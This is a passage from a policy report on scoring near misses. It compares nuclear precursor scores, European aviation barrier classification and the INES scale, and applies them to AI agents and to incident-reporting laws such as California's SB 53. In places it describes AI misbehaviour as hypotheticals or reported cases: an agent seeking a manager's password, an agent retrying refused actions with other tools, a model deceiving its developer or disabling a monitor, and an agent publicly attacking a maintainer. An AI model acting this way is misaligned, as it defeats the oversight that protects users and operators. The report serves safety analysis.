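Babcock & Wilcox and the regulator had both investigated the Davis-Besse event, but neither passed any of these warnings on to the utilities. At Babcock & Wilcox, the memo got lost between departments, and the people who best understood the plants had little contact with those who trained the operators. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at the company's plants before the accident, but the company had not told its customers about these failures or stressed them in its training. Its simulator also could not reproduce the conditions the crew at Three Mile Island would face.

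The regulator's safety reviews concentrated on large pipe breaks and single failures, so operators did not practise for two independent failures at once. The Reactor Safety Study had already found that small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could do the same damage. Its figures implied that an accident like Three Mile Island should be expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had accumulated by then. The study, which modelled the whole industry's risk, had therefore identified the danger before the Davis-Besse event, but the regulator had not used it systematically in its reviews.

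A high score for Davis-Besse might have drawn more attention to the memo by showing managers how serious the event was. But the crew at Three Mile Island needed a specific instruction to leave the pumps running, which a score does not provide.

### Where the event ranks

The precursor programme began only after the accident at Three Mile Island, so nobody could have used a score at the time. Its later scores still show where the Davis-Besse event would have ranked. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission lists 16 significant precursors, which are events that scored at least 10⁻³, between January 1977 and the accident.

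| Score | Events |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻¹ | Rancho Seco (March 1978) |
| 3 × 10⁻² | Davis-Besse (December 1977) |
| 10⁻² | Cooper (August 1977), Farley 1 (March 1978) |
| 6 × 10⁻³ | Three Mile Island 2 (April 1978), Beaver Valley 1 (July 1978) |
| 5 × 10⁻³ | Calvert Cliffs 1 (April 1978), St. Lucie 1 (May 1978), Salem 1 (November 1978) |
| 2 × 10⁻³ | Duane Arnold (March 1977), Brunswick 2 (July 1977) |
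| 10⁻³ | Crystal River (March 1977), Zion 2 (July 1977), **Davis-Besse (September 1977)**, Davis-Besse (November 1977), Beaver Valley 1 (January 1979) |

Eleven of the 16 score higher than the stuck valve, and the other four tie with it. In December of the same year, a test at Davis-Besse found both emergency feedwater pumps out of order, an event that scored thirty times as high. A regulator with time to study only the top five would have missed the stuck valve, but would have included it by studying every significant precursor, about one every seven weeks. The score works here as a threshold for choosing which events to study, but it gives no reason to single out the stuck valve from the others that meet it.

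The event at the top of the table, at Rancho Seco, does have something in common with the accident. Faulty instruments indicated that a steam generator held enough water, so operators were slow to supply more and the generator boiled dry. An investigator who followed the scores would have learned that instruments had misled a crew, but not about the particular mistake with the emergency pumps.

The stuck valve also made little difference to the programme's first estimate of total risk. Minarick and Kukielka (1982), in *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, screened about 19,400 event reports and found 169 precursors. They estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years, and named Three Mile Island, Rancho Seco and the Browns Ferry fire as the major contributors. Three Mile Island alone accounted for about half of the estimate. According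 to the report's preface, the figure might be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high.

A rough check suggests that 10⁻³ is a low estimate of the chance that a stuck-open relief valve leads to core damage in general. Counting Three Mile Island, relief valves had stuck open ten times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and one of those cases ended in core damage. If the chance had been 10⁻³ in each case, the chance of any core damage in ten cases would have been about 1%. If it had been one in ten, the chance would have been about 65%. This is weak evidence, because the accident prompted the count and is the last case in it, and because the cases may have differed in reactor power and in how quickly the crews reacted.

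The event trees in the programme's record suggest one way a score could come out too low. They include branches for whether the emergency pumps were available and whether the operator closed the block valve, but no separate branch for operators cutting back working pumps, which had already happened at Davis-Besse. They also have no branch for the reactor's power level.

### Reactor power and model capability

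The Babcock & Wilcox engineer's memo contained an escalation score in words. He took a harmless event, imagined it at a different reactor power and judged how likely a worse outcome would have been. Power is the closest nuclear counterpart to an AI model's capability, because it affects how much damage the same fault can do and how quickly. The change was also realistic, since a new reactor at 9% power will normally run at much higher power later, just as a company can expect to replace its AI agent's model with a stronger one.

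Part of his question had an answer in physics. After a reactor shuts down, radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing what is called decay heat. In a reactor that has run for a long time, decay heat starts at roughly 6% of the previous power and falls along a known curve. Davis-Besse was producing 263 megawatts of heat, so its decay heat would have started at no more than about 16 megawatts. At full power, about 2,770 megawatts, it would have started at about 166 megawatts. With ten times as much heat, the water covering the core boils away about ten times as fast if nothing replaces it.

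The crew's reaction was harder to predict. The Three Mile Island crew repeated the mistake with the pumps but did not recover as quickly. An analyst in 1978 who assumed a higher reactor power, but still assumed the crew would stop the leak in 25 minutes as at Davis-Besse, would have estimated the heat correctly and underestimated the length of the leak by a factor of about five.

The comparison is even weaker for AI. Running a reactor at higher power doesn't give its relief valve new ways to fail, but an AI system may behave differently as it becomes more capable. Capability also has no single unit like the megawatt, and no known curve relates it to harm. For the invoice agent, an analyst can calculate the loss from twenty bundled payments, but not the chance that a more capable model will look for a manager's password.

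### Scoring a shut-down reactor as if it were running

The precursor programme has scored an event partly as if it had happened in another operating state. St. Lucie 1 lost power during Hurricane David while the reactor was shut down. The analysts scored the event at 3 × 10⁻³ by assuming a 0.75 probability that it could have occurred with the reactor at power.

If the shutdown case added almost nothing, the score at power must have been

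3 × 10⁻³ ÷ 0.75 = 4 × 10⁻³.

The published score is then an average over two operating states, weighted by how likely each was. The 0.75 weight for being at power may be too high if operators tend to shut reactors down when a hurricane approaches, because a storm would then be less likely than other causes of power loss to occur while a plant is at power. But an error in the weight matters little here, since even a weight of 1 would raise the score by only a third.

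The same method changes the ranking when applied to the stuck valve at Davis-Besse. If "perhaps probable" in the engineer's memo means 0.5 and the weight is again 0.75, the score ignoring the low-power case is 0.375, which would put the event at the top of the table, above Rancho Seco. Even if the engineer's estimate was ten times too high, the score is 0.0375 and the event comes second. A fair ranking would have to treat the other events in the same way, because some of them also happened at reduced power or during a shutdown. The April 1978 event at Three Mile Island, for example, began at 30% power.

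A company could calculate such an average for its AI agent. The invoice agent's order had a 0.02 chance of causing a loss with the current model and 0.074 with the stronger one. If the company plans to give three quarters of its invoices to the stronger model, the average is

0.75 × 0.074 + 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.06.

The company chooses the 0.75, so it can know that number exactly, but the average doesn't show how much of the 0.06 comes from the guesswork behind the 0.074.

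## Scoring without event trees: European aviation and the international nuclear event scale

Airlines receive many reports of harmless events and must decide which to investigate, but they have no risk model that lists thousands of accident sequences for each flight. In Europe, airlines and aviation authorities decide by asking what accident an event could have become and which safeguards remained to prevent it. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) rates harmless events at nuclear sites in much the same way. Both methods count safeguards rather than calculate a probability, so a trained person can apply them with a form and a table.

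### Two questions about one flight

Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS), a working group of aviation safety specialists, designed the Event Risk Classification (ERC) around 2008, mainly for airlines. The UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, describes the method in *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024). The analyst asks what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident, and then how effective the remaining barriers (safeguards) were.

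The two answers determine the event's box on a four-by-four grid. The grid holds 13 values, which rise steeply from 1 for a benign event to 2,500, and three colour bands show how urgently the airline should act. Airlines may change the values and the bands.

An ordinary risk matrix requires an estimate of how often something is likely to happen, which analysts often have to guess. The ERC doesn't require this estimate because the event has already happened. Its value applies only to that event, like the replay score for the invoice agent. Chakib (2021), in *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies*, warns that the ERC does not replace a safety risk assessment. For a recurring problem or a planned change, the ARMS group designed a separate method, which multiplies four factors: prevention, avoidance, recovery and loss minimisation.

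### The worst likely accident

European Union law has its own version, the European Risk Classification Scheme, which national authorities and the EU's aviation safety agency have applied since January 2021. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires them to score the risk of an occurrence "and not its actual outcome". They must identify the worst likely accident and judge how close the event came to it.

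The analyst first chooses the type of accident from ten "key risk areas". These are airborne collision, aircraft upset (roughly, loss of control), collision on the runway, excursion from the runway, fire and smoke, ground damage, collision with an obstacle in flight, collision with terrain, other injuries, and security. The analyst then assigns a severity letter based on the number of people who could have died. A large cargo aircraft counts the same as an airliner with more than 100 passengers, even though it carries only a crew. The letter depends on the size of the aircraft and where it was flying, so a half-empty airliner scores no lower than a full one.

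The last part of the rating is a barrier score from 0 to 9, where 0 means no barriers were left and the accident happened. The regulation also gives each combination a number, so that analysts can add events together, and suggests three colours.

| Letter | Possible deaths | Number at barrier score 0 | Red | Yellow | Green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | 1,000,000 | X0–X2 | X3–X4 | X5–X9 |
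| S | 20 to 100 | 500,000 | S0–S2 | S3–S4 | S5–S9 |
| M | 2 to 19 | 100,000 | M0–M1 | M2–M3 | M4–M9 |
| I | 1 | 10,000 | I0 | I1–I2 | I3–I9 |
| E | None, injuries only | 1,000 | none | E0–E1 | E2–E9 |

Each step up in the barrier score divides the number by ten, so X1 is worth 100,000 and X2 is worth 10,000. A further letter, A, means that no accident was likely and is worth zero. Every red box is worth at least 5,000, every yellow box between 50 and 1,000, and every green box 10 or less.

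### Eight barriers and a near collision

To find the barrier score, the analyst works through eight barriers in a fixed order and identifies the one that stopped the event. That barrier counts, and so does every later one that was still in place. Earlier barriers do not count, because they did not prevent the accident. The analyst adds the weights of the barriers that count, halves the sum and rounds up.

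The results in the table are for an event that could have killed more than 100 people but was stopped by the named barrier, with all the later barriers still in place.

| Barrier | Weight | Sum of weights | Score | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 | 17 | X9 | 0.001 |
| 2. Tactical planning before the flight | 2 | 12 | X6 | 1 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | 10 | X5 | 10 |
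| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | 7 | X4 | 100 |
| 5. Warning systems, and action on the warning | 3 | 5 | X3 | 1,000 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 | 2 | X1 | 100,000 |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 | 1 | X1 | 100,000 |

The eighth barrier, also with a weight of 1, covers events with little energy and applies only to ground damage, excursions and injuries.

In an invented event on a clear day, a controller's mistake sends a 180-seat airliner climbing through the altitude of another airliner. Neither the controller nor the crews notice. Collision warnings sound in both cockpits, the crews follow the instructions, and the aircraft pass at a safe distance.

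The accident type is an airborne collision and more than 100 people could have died, so the letter is X. The warning system stopped the event, which adds 3. The pilots could still have seen each other and turned away, so late recovery adds 1. The seventh barrier adds 1 because aircraft on crossing paths may miss each other by luck. The sum is 5, and half of that rounds up to 3, so the event scores X3, which is yellow and has a number of 1,000.

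If the same thing happens in cloud, the pilots cannot see each other, so the sum falls to 4 and the score becomes X2, which is red and has a value of 10,000. But an event that the pilots escape by a last-second turn scores the same as one they escape by luck alone, because sums of 2 and 1 both round to a barrier score of 1. Losing a barrier with a weight of 1 can therefore raise the event's value tenfold or leave it unchanged.

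### The probabilities behind the weights

A common objection to schemes like this is that they do arithmetic on ranks. Adding a first place to a third place in a race gives no information about running times, and adding barrier weights might be equally meaningless.

The European numbers stand up to this objection fairly well, because they behave like probabilities in disguise. At a barrier score of 0, they fit 100, 50, 10 and 1 deaths at 10,000 points each. Since each step in the barrier score divides the number by ten, a score of X3 implies one chance in a thousand of the accident. Two points of weight make one step, so a barrier with weight w fails with an implied probability of

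10^(−w/2).

A weight of 5 then means that a barrier fails about once in 316 times, a weight of 3 once in 32, a weight of 2 once in ten and a weight of 1 once in three. Adding the weights is the same as multiplying these probabilities along a path of an event tree. The regulation does not present its weights this way or explain where they come from, but this reading fits its tables.

The hidden probabilities are harder to check. The scheme gives a warning system the same weight whether it warns of a collision or a fire, and whether the aircraft is new or old. Authorities could test the weights against their records. Suppose 10,000 conflicts between airliners, all in clear weather, get as far as the warning system. If X3 is right, about ten should end in a collision. If none does, the weights are almost certainly too pessimistic, because the chance of seeing none when ten are expected is about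 one in 22,000.

Both ICAO and the European Commission want analysts to add up scores to track risk over time, but this leads to a different form of the double counting seen in the nuclear scores. Suppose 1,000 mistakes each meet two barriers in turn, and each barrier fails one time in ten.

| Where the event stops | Events | Chance of an accident if replayed from there | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
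| First barrier | 900 | 0.01 | 9 |
| Second barrier | 90 | 0.1 | 9 |
| Nowhere (an accident) | 10 | 1 | 10 |

The harmless events add up to 18 accidents, but only ten happened. Each additional barrier adds almost ten more. If every event began at the first barrier and someone reported it, the seven barriers in the table, with their implied probabilities, would make the harmless events add up to about six times the true number of accidents.

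This matters less for a trend, because a constant excess cancels out when an authority compares one year with the next. But reporting habits can change. An airline that begins to report many more minor events will raise its total, though probably not by much, since a thousand X5 events count for no more than one X2.

### Counting layers at nuclear sites

Experts convened by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed INES in 1990 to help the public understand how serious a nuclear event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and Levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level meant to be about ten times as severe as the one below. Three Mile Island is rated Level 5 and Chernobyl Level 7. Events without safety significance are rated Level 0. According to the IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), rating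 only actual consequences would put every harmless equipment failure at Level 0, so the scale has covered potential consequences from the start.

An event that did no harm can reach Level 3 at most. For reactors in cold shutdown, research reactors and fuel plants, the rating depends mainly on the maximum potential consequence and the number of safety layers that remained. The maximum potential consequence is the level an accident could reach if every relevant safety provision failed. It depends on the type of operation, not the particular event. A small research reactor has a lower maximum because it holds less radioactive material.

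| Safety layers remaining | Worst accident at Levels 5–7 | Worst accident at Levels 3–4 | Worst accident at Levels 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than three | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| One or none | 3 | 2 | 1 |

A safety layer is a group of provisions that works independently of the other layers. Two instruments that act through one interlock count as one layer, while two pumps that could each do the whole job count as two, unless both rely on a support system that has no spare. The IAEA expects a layer to fail about once in every hundred times the plant needs it.

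With three such layers left, the chance that all of them fail is one in a million, the same as the US regulator's basic threshold for a precursor. Losing one more layer makes an accident a hundred times more likely but raises the rating by only one level, and the levels are supposed to be about ten times apart. The objection to doing arithmetic on ranks therefore applies more strongly to INES levels than to the European numbers. It matters little as long as people use the levels to describe single events, and the IAEA advises against using them to compare facilities or countries.

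In one of the manual's examples, the reactor was shut down and two heat exchangers were removing the remaining heat. A rise in pressure closed the valves in the pipes leading to them, and cooling stopped. Alarms alerted the operators, who lowered the pressure and reopened the valves before the temperature passed its limit. A power reactor holds enough radioactive material for an accident above Level 4 even when it is shut down, so the first column of ratings applies. Four layers of equipment remained, and the water would have heated so slowly that the operators even had time for repairs. The event is rated Level 0 because more than three layers remained.

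In a harder example, the valves closed again, this time because of a false signal, when the reactor had only one heat exchanger in use and its steam generators were open for work. The manual counts two layers, the cooling system itself and the long time available to add water, which would normally give Level 2. But the operators had at least ten hours before the temperature would have reached its operating limit. The manual treats this much time as a highly reliable layer, which lowers the rating to Level 0.

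### Safeguards that share a cause

Adding weights or counting layers works only if the safeguards fail independently. The European scheme has no separate correction for safeguards that fail from a shared cause. An analyst who suspects a shared cause can mark a barrier as "Failed Assumed", which removes its whole weight, but can't record that the barrier has become less reliable.

The nuclear scale deals with the problem first by counting provisions as one layer if they depend on the same support system or operator action. The rater may then add at most one level in total for a common cause of failure, poor procedures or a weak safety culture, without exceeding the maximum for that type of operation.

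In one of the manual's examples, an electrical fault at a plant raised the voltage and knocked out two of the four devices that should have kept power flowing without interruption, so two of the four emergency diesel generators could not connect. The reactor shut down safely, and the remaining equipment was more than sufficient. Investigators then found that the same surge could easily have disabled all four devices. The basic rating, from a separate method for reactors running at power, was Level 1, and this shared weakness raised it to Level 2.

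The one-level rise is the same for a remote possibility as for a near certainty. The US handbook's calculation for three diesels instead uses records of past failures to work out how much one failure should raise the probability of losing all three. A fixed rise is cruder, but it needs no records and still lets a rater who has noticed a shared weakness include it in the rating.

### Would two raters agree?

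Actual harm usually leaves evidence that raters can check, but potential harm depends on what each rater imagines. A scale that scores potential harm therefore needs evidence that different raters reach similar results. Hospitals that grade incidents by both actual and potential harm face the same problem.

According to ICAO, judging the remaining barriers is "far less subjective" than filling in a typical risk matrix, if experts do it. Its guidance includes no figures on how often assessors agree to support this. The argument is plausible, since analysts no longer have to estimate how often the event occurs, but the European rules still leave them plenty of room to disagree.

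One analyst might decide that the pilots in the near collision could have seen each other and score the event yellow, while another might decide that they couldn't and score it red. The category "Remaining Assumed" lets an analyst count a barrier without knowing whether it was there. Analysts may also disagree about which barrier stopped the event. If a pilot had spotted the other aircraft just before the warning sounded, an analyst who credits situational awareness would score the event X4, and one who credits the warning system would score it X3.

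The choice of accident can matter even more. The regulation's main text bases the score on the "worst likely" accident, while its annex bases it on the "most likely type" of accident. Suppose a large airliner lands too fast and stops just short of the runway's end, with a construction crew working beyond it. Running off the runway, called an excursion, can score no higher than S in the scheme, and an excursion that would probably cause only injuries scores E. At the same barrier score, S counts 500 times as much as E.

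A simple percentage can make agreement look better than it is, because most reports describe minor events. Suppose that two analysts each mark ten of the same 100 reports red, and only five reports appear on both lists. They agree on 90 of the 100 reports, yet on just half of each other's red ones. Statisticians often use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

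Here chance alone would produce agreement of 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For a company that investigates only red events, the overlap between the red lists matters most.

The authorities that run these schemes have ways to limit disagreement. The IAEA provides training and dozens of worked examples, and lets countries issue a provisional rating and correct it later. It still warns that consistency is difficult at the boundary between Levels 0 and 1, which determines whether a harmless event appears on the scale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) has an article on reviewing, amending and endorsing risk classifications. A second reader can catch mistakes, but if they see the first score before judging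 the event, agreement between the two scores is poor evidence that the scale is reliable.

Raters may also have a reason to prefer a lower score. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) compared reporting in nine safety-critical industries and concluded that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from reporting. A company that expects a penalty for a red score has a similar reason to assume that one more barrier remained.

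### When a near miss looks like a success

People can also misjudge an event because it ended well. Suppose two airline crews each misread their assigned altitude. One crew meets no other aircraft, and the other avoids a collision only by luck. A manager who judges by the outcome may see two successful flights, although the second crew's near miss shows how the mistake could kill people.

Repeated escapes can make the mistake more tempting, as they did with the foam strikes on the space shuttle. If landing after coming in too fast ends in an accident one time in fifty, a crew has about an 82% chance of doing it safely ten times in a row, and may then take those ten landings as evidence that the practice is safe.

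A barrier scale counters this tendency because the rater must name what stopped the event. If it was luck, the European scheme assigns a weight of 1, and an airliner's narrow escape scores X1, well inside the red area. The score is still X1 if the rater mistakes luck for a skilful last-second turn, but mistaking it for good situational awareness can lower the score greatly. If two aircraft miss each other only because one crew happened to turn around a cloud, and the rater credits the crew with seeing the danger, the score can fall to X4, which corresponds to 100 instead of 100,000.

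### Borrowing the method for AI agents

These scales would appeal to an AI company mainly because it could start using one without anything like a reactor model. It would still need its own list of safeguards. ICAO notes that the ARMS group never intended the ERC for industries other than aviation, and that even other aviation organisations, such as air traffic control, need a barrier model adapted to their work. Wei and Heim describe the investigation of AI incidents as immature, which makes it harder to know which safeguards an AI company should list.

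The company would also need at least rough failure rates. The invoice agent's permission limit fails one time in ten and the clerk misses one bad order in five, so neither comes close to the IAEA's standard for a safety layer. Together they fail one time in fifty, so they count as slightly less than one layer. Every unauthorised order would therefore fall in the bottom row of the nuclear table, and the company could not use the ratings to decide which order to investigate first.

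Weights like the European ones would work better. Reversing the formula for w gives the permission limit a weight of 2 and the clerk a weight of 1.4. Their sum of 3.4 implies a probability of 10^(−1.7), or 0.02, the same score as the event tree gave. If the company rounds the clerk's weight to 1 and then rounds as the regulation does, the result is 0.01. An error of a factor of two hardly matters for choosing which events to investigate, but the scale still depends on probabilities that someone chose when setting the weights.

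Another limitation ICAO lists is that the ERC rests on a linear model of accidents. The European scheme likewise assumes that an event meets its barriers in a fixed order, and it ignores those before the one that worked. An aircraft that has passed through a conflict doesn't go back and try again, but an AI agent may respond to a refusal by starting over with a different tool and meeting the earlier safeguards again. The company would have to decide whether to score each attempt or the whole run as one event. If it scores only the last refusal, a run with fifty attempts looks no worse than a run with one.

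## Which harmless AI events must be reported today

European aviation authorities have to score harmless events, but no AI law requires anything similar. Most AI laws require a report only after an event has done harm. The main exception is California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025 and covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

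California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law lists four kinds of incident, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents. Three require harm: theft or alteration of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model with the same result, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth requires no harm and covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

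This law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

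The deception clause is narrow. If someone steals a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer doesn't have to report the theft. The invoice agent falls outside the clause too, even in the stronger version where it finds a manager's password, because it gets around the controls of the company using it, not those of the model's developer. The clause also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but deception during a test of hacking skill could still count because that test has a different purpose.

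### A judgement about the future with no method

To decide whether a deception is reportable, a developer has to judge what it could lead to. SB 53 prescribes no method for this and does not define "materially". Suppose an event raises a developer's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from one in ten million to one in a million. The estimate has grown tenfold, but the increase is just short of the 10⁻⁶ that would make an equipment fault at an American reactor a precursor. Two developers could reasonably disagree about whether such an increase is material.

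The law also doesn't specify what the increase should be measured against. If it is measured against the developer's own earlier assessment, a company that had already rated its model dangerous might argue that the event demonstrated nothing new, while a company that had rated the same model safe would have to report it.

It is also unclear whether the deception must add to the risk or only reveal it. Suppose a model switches off a monitor and the developer restores it within a minute. The added risk is tiny, as it was during the four minutes when Watts Bar 2 had no working train of a cooling system. But the developer has learned that the model will disable a monitor, and that may matter a great deal however short the outage was. The word "demonstrates" seems to fit the second reading better, though a lawyer could argue for either.

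Developers could supply the missing scoring method themselves. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. A company that wrote a scoring method and a threshold into its framework would therefore have to use them. This would make its decisions more consistent, but each company could still choose a different threshold.

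A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The 24-hour deadline also depends on what could happen next, but it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

The reporting form has to cover only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. A developer could include a score in the reasons, but could also simply assert that the incident qualifies. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders cannot compare how different developers interpret the clause. The state will publish anonymised summaries each year, and the first is due on 1 January 2027,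 according to the entry for the Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

### New York, the EU and two wider definitions

New York's RAISE Act originally tied reportable incidents to a critical harm threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The amended version instead adopts California's definition, including the deception clause, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), and developers in both states will then face the same undefined test.

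The EU AI Act requires reports of "serious incidents", which in most cases means harm that has occurred. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment. It also covers breaches of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights, whatever the level of harm. Reports are due within 2 days for disruption of infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases.

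That reporting duty was due to start in August 2026 for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July has postponed the rules for such systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This may also delay the first reports. The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models mentions near misses, but only as material for other tasks, such as updating a risk assessment.

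The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, defines an AI incident as an event that has led to harm and an AI hazard as one that could plausibly lead to an incident. The refused payment order is a hazard if a financial loss counts as harm to property. But plausibility is judged yes or no, so an order with a 2% chance of causing a loss and one with a 20% chance are both hazards.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that anyone can contribute to, accepts reports of "near harm" as well as alleged harm. The refused order would probably meet its definition, but someone outside the company would first have to hear about it.

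| Rule or definition | Harmless events it covers | Is reporting compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Deception of the developer that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Yes |
| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | Yes, from 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Some breaches of fundamental-rights obligations | Yes, but postponed for high-risk systems |
| OECD | Hazards that could plausibly lead to harm | No |
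| AI Incident Database | Near harm | No |

### A framework with a route for near misses

The eight criteria that flagged the exposed database of AI agents come from a framework for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response. Gomez, Ball and colleagues published the full version in April 2026 as *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. An official works through a flowchart that ends in one of three results: "escalate", which mobilises other countries; "alert", which passes on information or offers support; or "discard".

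After checking that AI was a cause and that the system is in scope, the official looks for three triggers. Any one of them leads straight to escalation, whether or not there has been harm. The first is that an AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is that someone has taken the weights of a model with serious potential for misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the weights are contained. The third is that a developer can't confirm that it can correct or shut down its system.

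These triggers work like a high score fixed in advance for a whole type of event. They resemble the World Health Organization's rule that countries must always report a case of smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks. Nobody has to estimate a probability while the weights are spreading. The drawback is that the triggers treat a theft by a careless amateur the same as one by a hostile state.

Acting this early matters because the developer may never see the harm. A company can discover that someone has copied its weights, but it can't easily observe what the thief does with them. Gomez and Machado warn in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* that rules requiring confirmed harm will typically apply to such cases only after severe and irreversible damage has spread. SB 53 has this weakness when weights are stolen.

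If no trigger applies, the official checks whether the event belongs to a pattern. Events with a shared cause count as one if they fall within a set period, which is about 30 days for a technical cause, such as a common model, 60 days for a similar way of using AI, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different models. The official then rates the harm on MIT's five-level scale. A rating of 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic) in any category of harm leads to escalation. Lesser harm can also lead to escalation if it spreads across borders, or if it is irreversible and has consequences abroad.

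Grouping harmless events does little to make them reportable, because the framework adds up the harm in each cluster. A hundred refused payment orders from one faulty model would form a cluster with a total harm of zero.

The official considers near misses last, under a separate test that asks whether the averted event would have reached Level 4 or 5 and whether the same failure could affect other developers' systems or other countries. If both answers are yes, the result is an alert. Otherwise the official discards the event, although a developer or national authority may still follow it up. A near miss cannot lead to escalation by this route.

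This test does not include probability, so an event stopped by a single weak safeguard gets the same result as one with four strong safeguards still in place, if the official considers both "closely averted". Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that harm averted by a working control differs from harm averted by chance, and that their framework does not yet specify how to classify such cases. The European aviation scheme makes that distinction by giving luck a much lower weight than most other barriers.

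### Testing the framework on ten incidents

The team tested the framework by running ten incidents, and variations on them, through the flowchart. Five were escalated, two led to an alert and three were discarded. The escalated cases included a state-sponsored cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, and sexualised deepfakes that xAI's Grok produced at a peak of about 6,700 an hour.

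One alert was about the exposed database, which security researchers had found before anyone was known to have exploited it. The other was about an AI agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code.

One discarded case was an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin, which the authorities disrupted in November 2025. Nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused was a doctor who already knew some toxicology. If investigators had found that a chatbot gave him expert-level help, the first trigger would have applied. The result therefore depended on whether he had received such help, which estimating the potential harm could not establish.

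Another discarded case shows how a company can misjudge future harm. OpenAI closed a user's account over violent activity but did not alert the police, because the case fell below its internal threshold for a credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a school shooting in Canada. The framework discarded the case because AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not a cause of the attack.

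The test is useful for finding gaps, but it is weak evidence that officials would agree on the results. The team applied its own criteria, and its paper explains the deepfake result in two ways. In one passage the combined harm crosses the severity threshold, while in another it stays at Level 3 and the case is escalated because the harm spread across borders. The paper also proposes no excluded domains, yet the team discarded a case of military targeting because it was military. If the framework's designers can reach two answers with time to reflect, officials in a hurry probably will too.

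All ten incidents were also public, so the test can't show how the framework would handle blocked actions that only a company knows about.

### Severity ratings from a language model

In MIT's AI Incident Tracker, a language model uses written reports to rate incidents on the same five-level scale. It assigns severity by type of harm, such as physical injury, financial loss or damage to privacy. This is much faster than human rating and covers incidents that nobody has had time to classify. When researchers reviewed the AI Incident Database, only 214 of more than 750 incidents had annotations from one widely used classification of harm.

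MIT's researchers estimate that about 20% of the model's ratings differ from a human's by one or two points. Gomez and colleagues call a 20% disagreement rate unacceptable for deciding when to trigger a response. Suppose 1,000 incidents include 200 that belong at Level 3, 40 at Level 4 and none at Level 5. If a fifth of the ratings are wrong by one point, half of them upwards, 20 Level 3 incidents move up to Level 4 and four Level 4 incidents drop to Level 3. The list of severe incidents (Levels 4 and 5) then has 56 entries, more than a third of which belong at Level 3.

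Errors like these may matter little in a chart of trends across hundreds of incidents, but they matter much more when a single rating decides whether someone investigates. The 20% figure applies to harm that occurred. Ratings of potential harm would probably vary more, because news reports rarely describe which safeguards remained.

### Why near misses go uncollected

Mature high-risk industries formally monitor near misses to detect problems, but in a July 2026 review, Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. They also examined the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers. Many developers let users report problems or paid for reports of security flaws, but only about half described a dedicated process for investigating and responding to incidents.

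Near misses are hard to collect partly because they have no victims to report them. The review cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Customers complain when they lose money, but not about a payment that never went out. Developers hold most of the evidence of near misses but, Gomez and colleagues argue, have the least incentive to report them.

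Better collection would help only if the records included the facts needed to score an event. For the invoice agent, those facts would include at least the following.

| What to record | The invoice agent | Use in a score |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, instructions and inputs | The model, its task and the misread credit note | Re-running the event |
| Permissions at the time | Could draft payments but not release them | Finding what else the agent could have done |
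| Every attempt and what stopped it | One order, refused by the payment system | Finding where the sequence stopped |
| Safeguards that remained | The clerk's morning check | Drawing the remaining branches |
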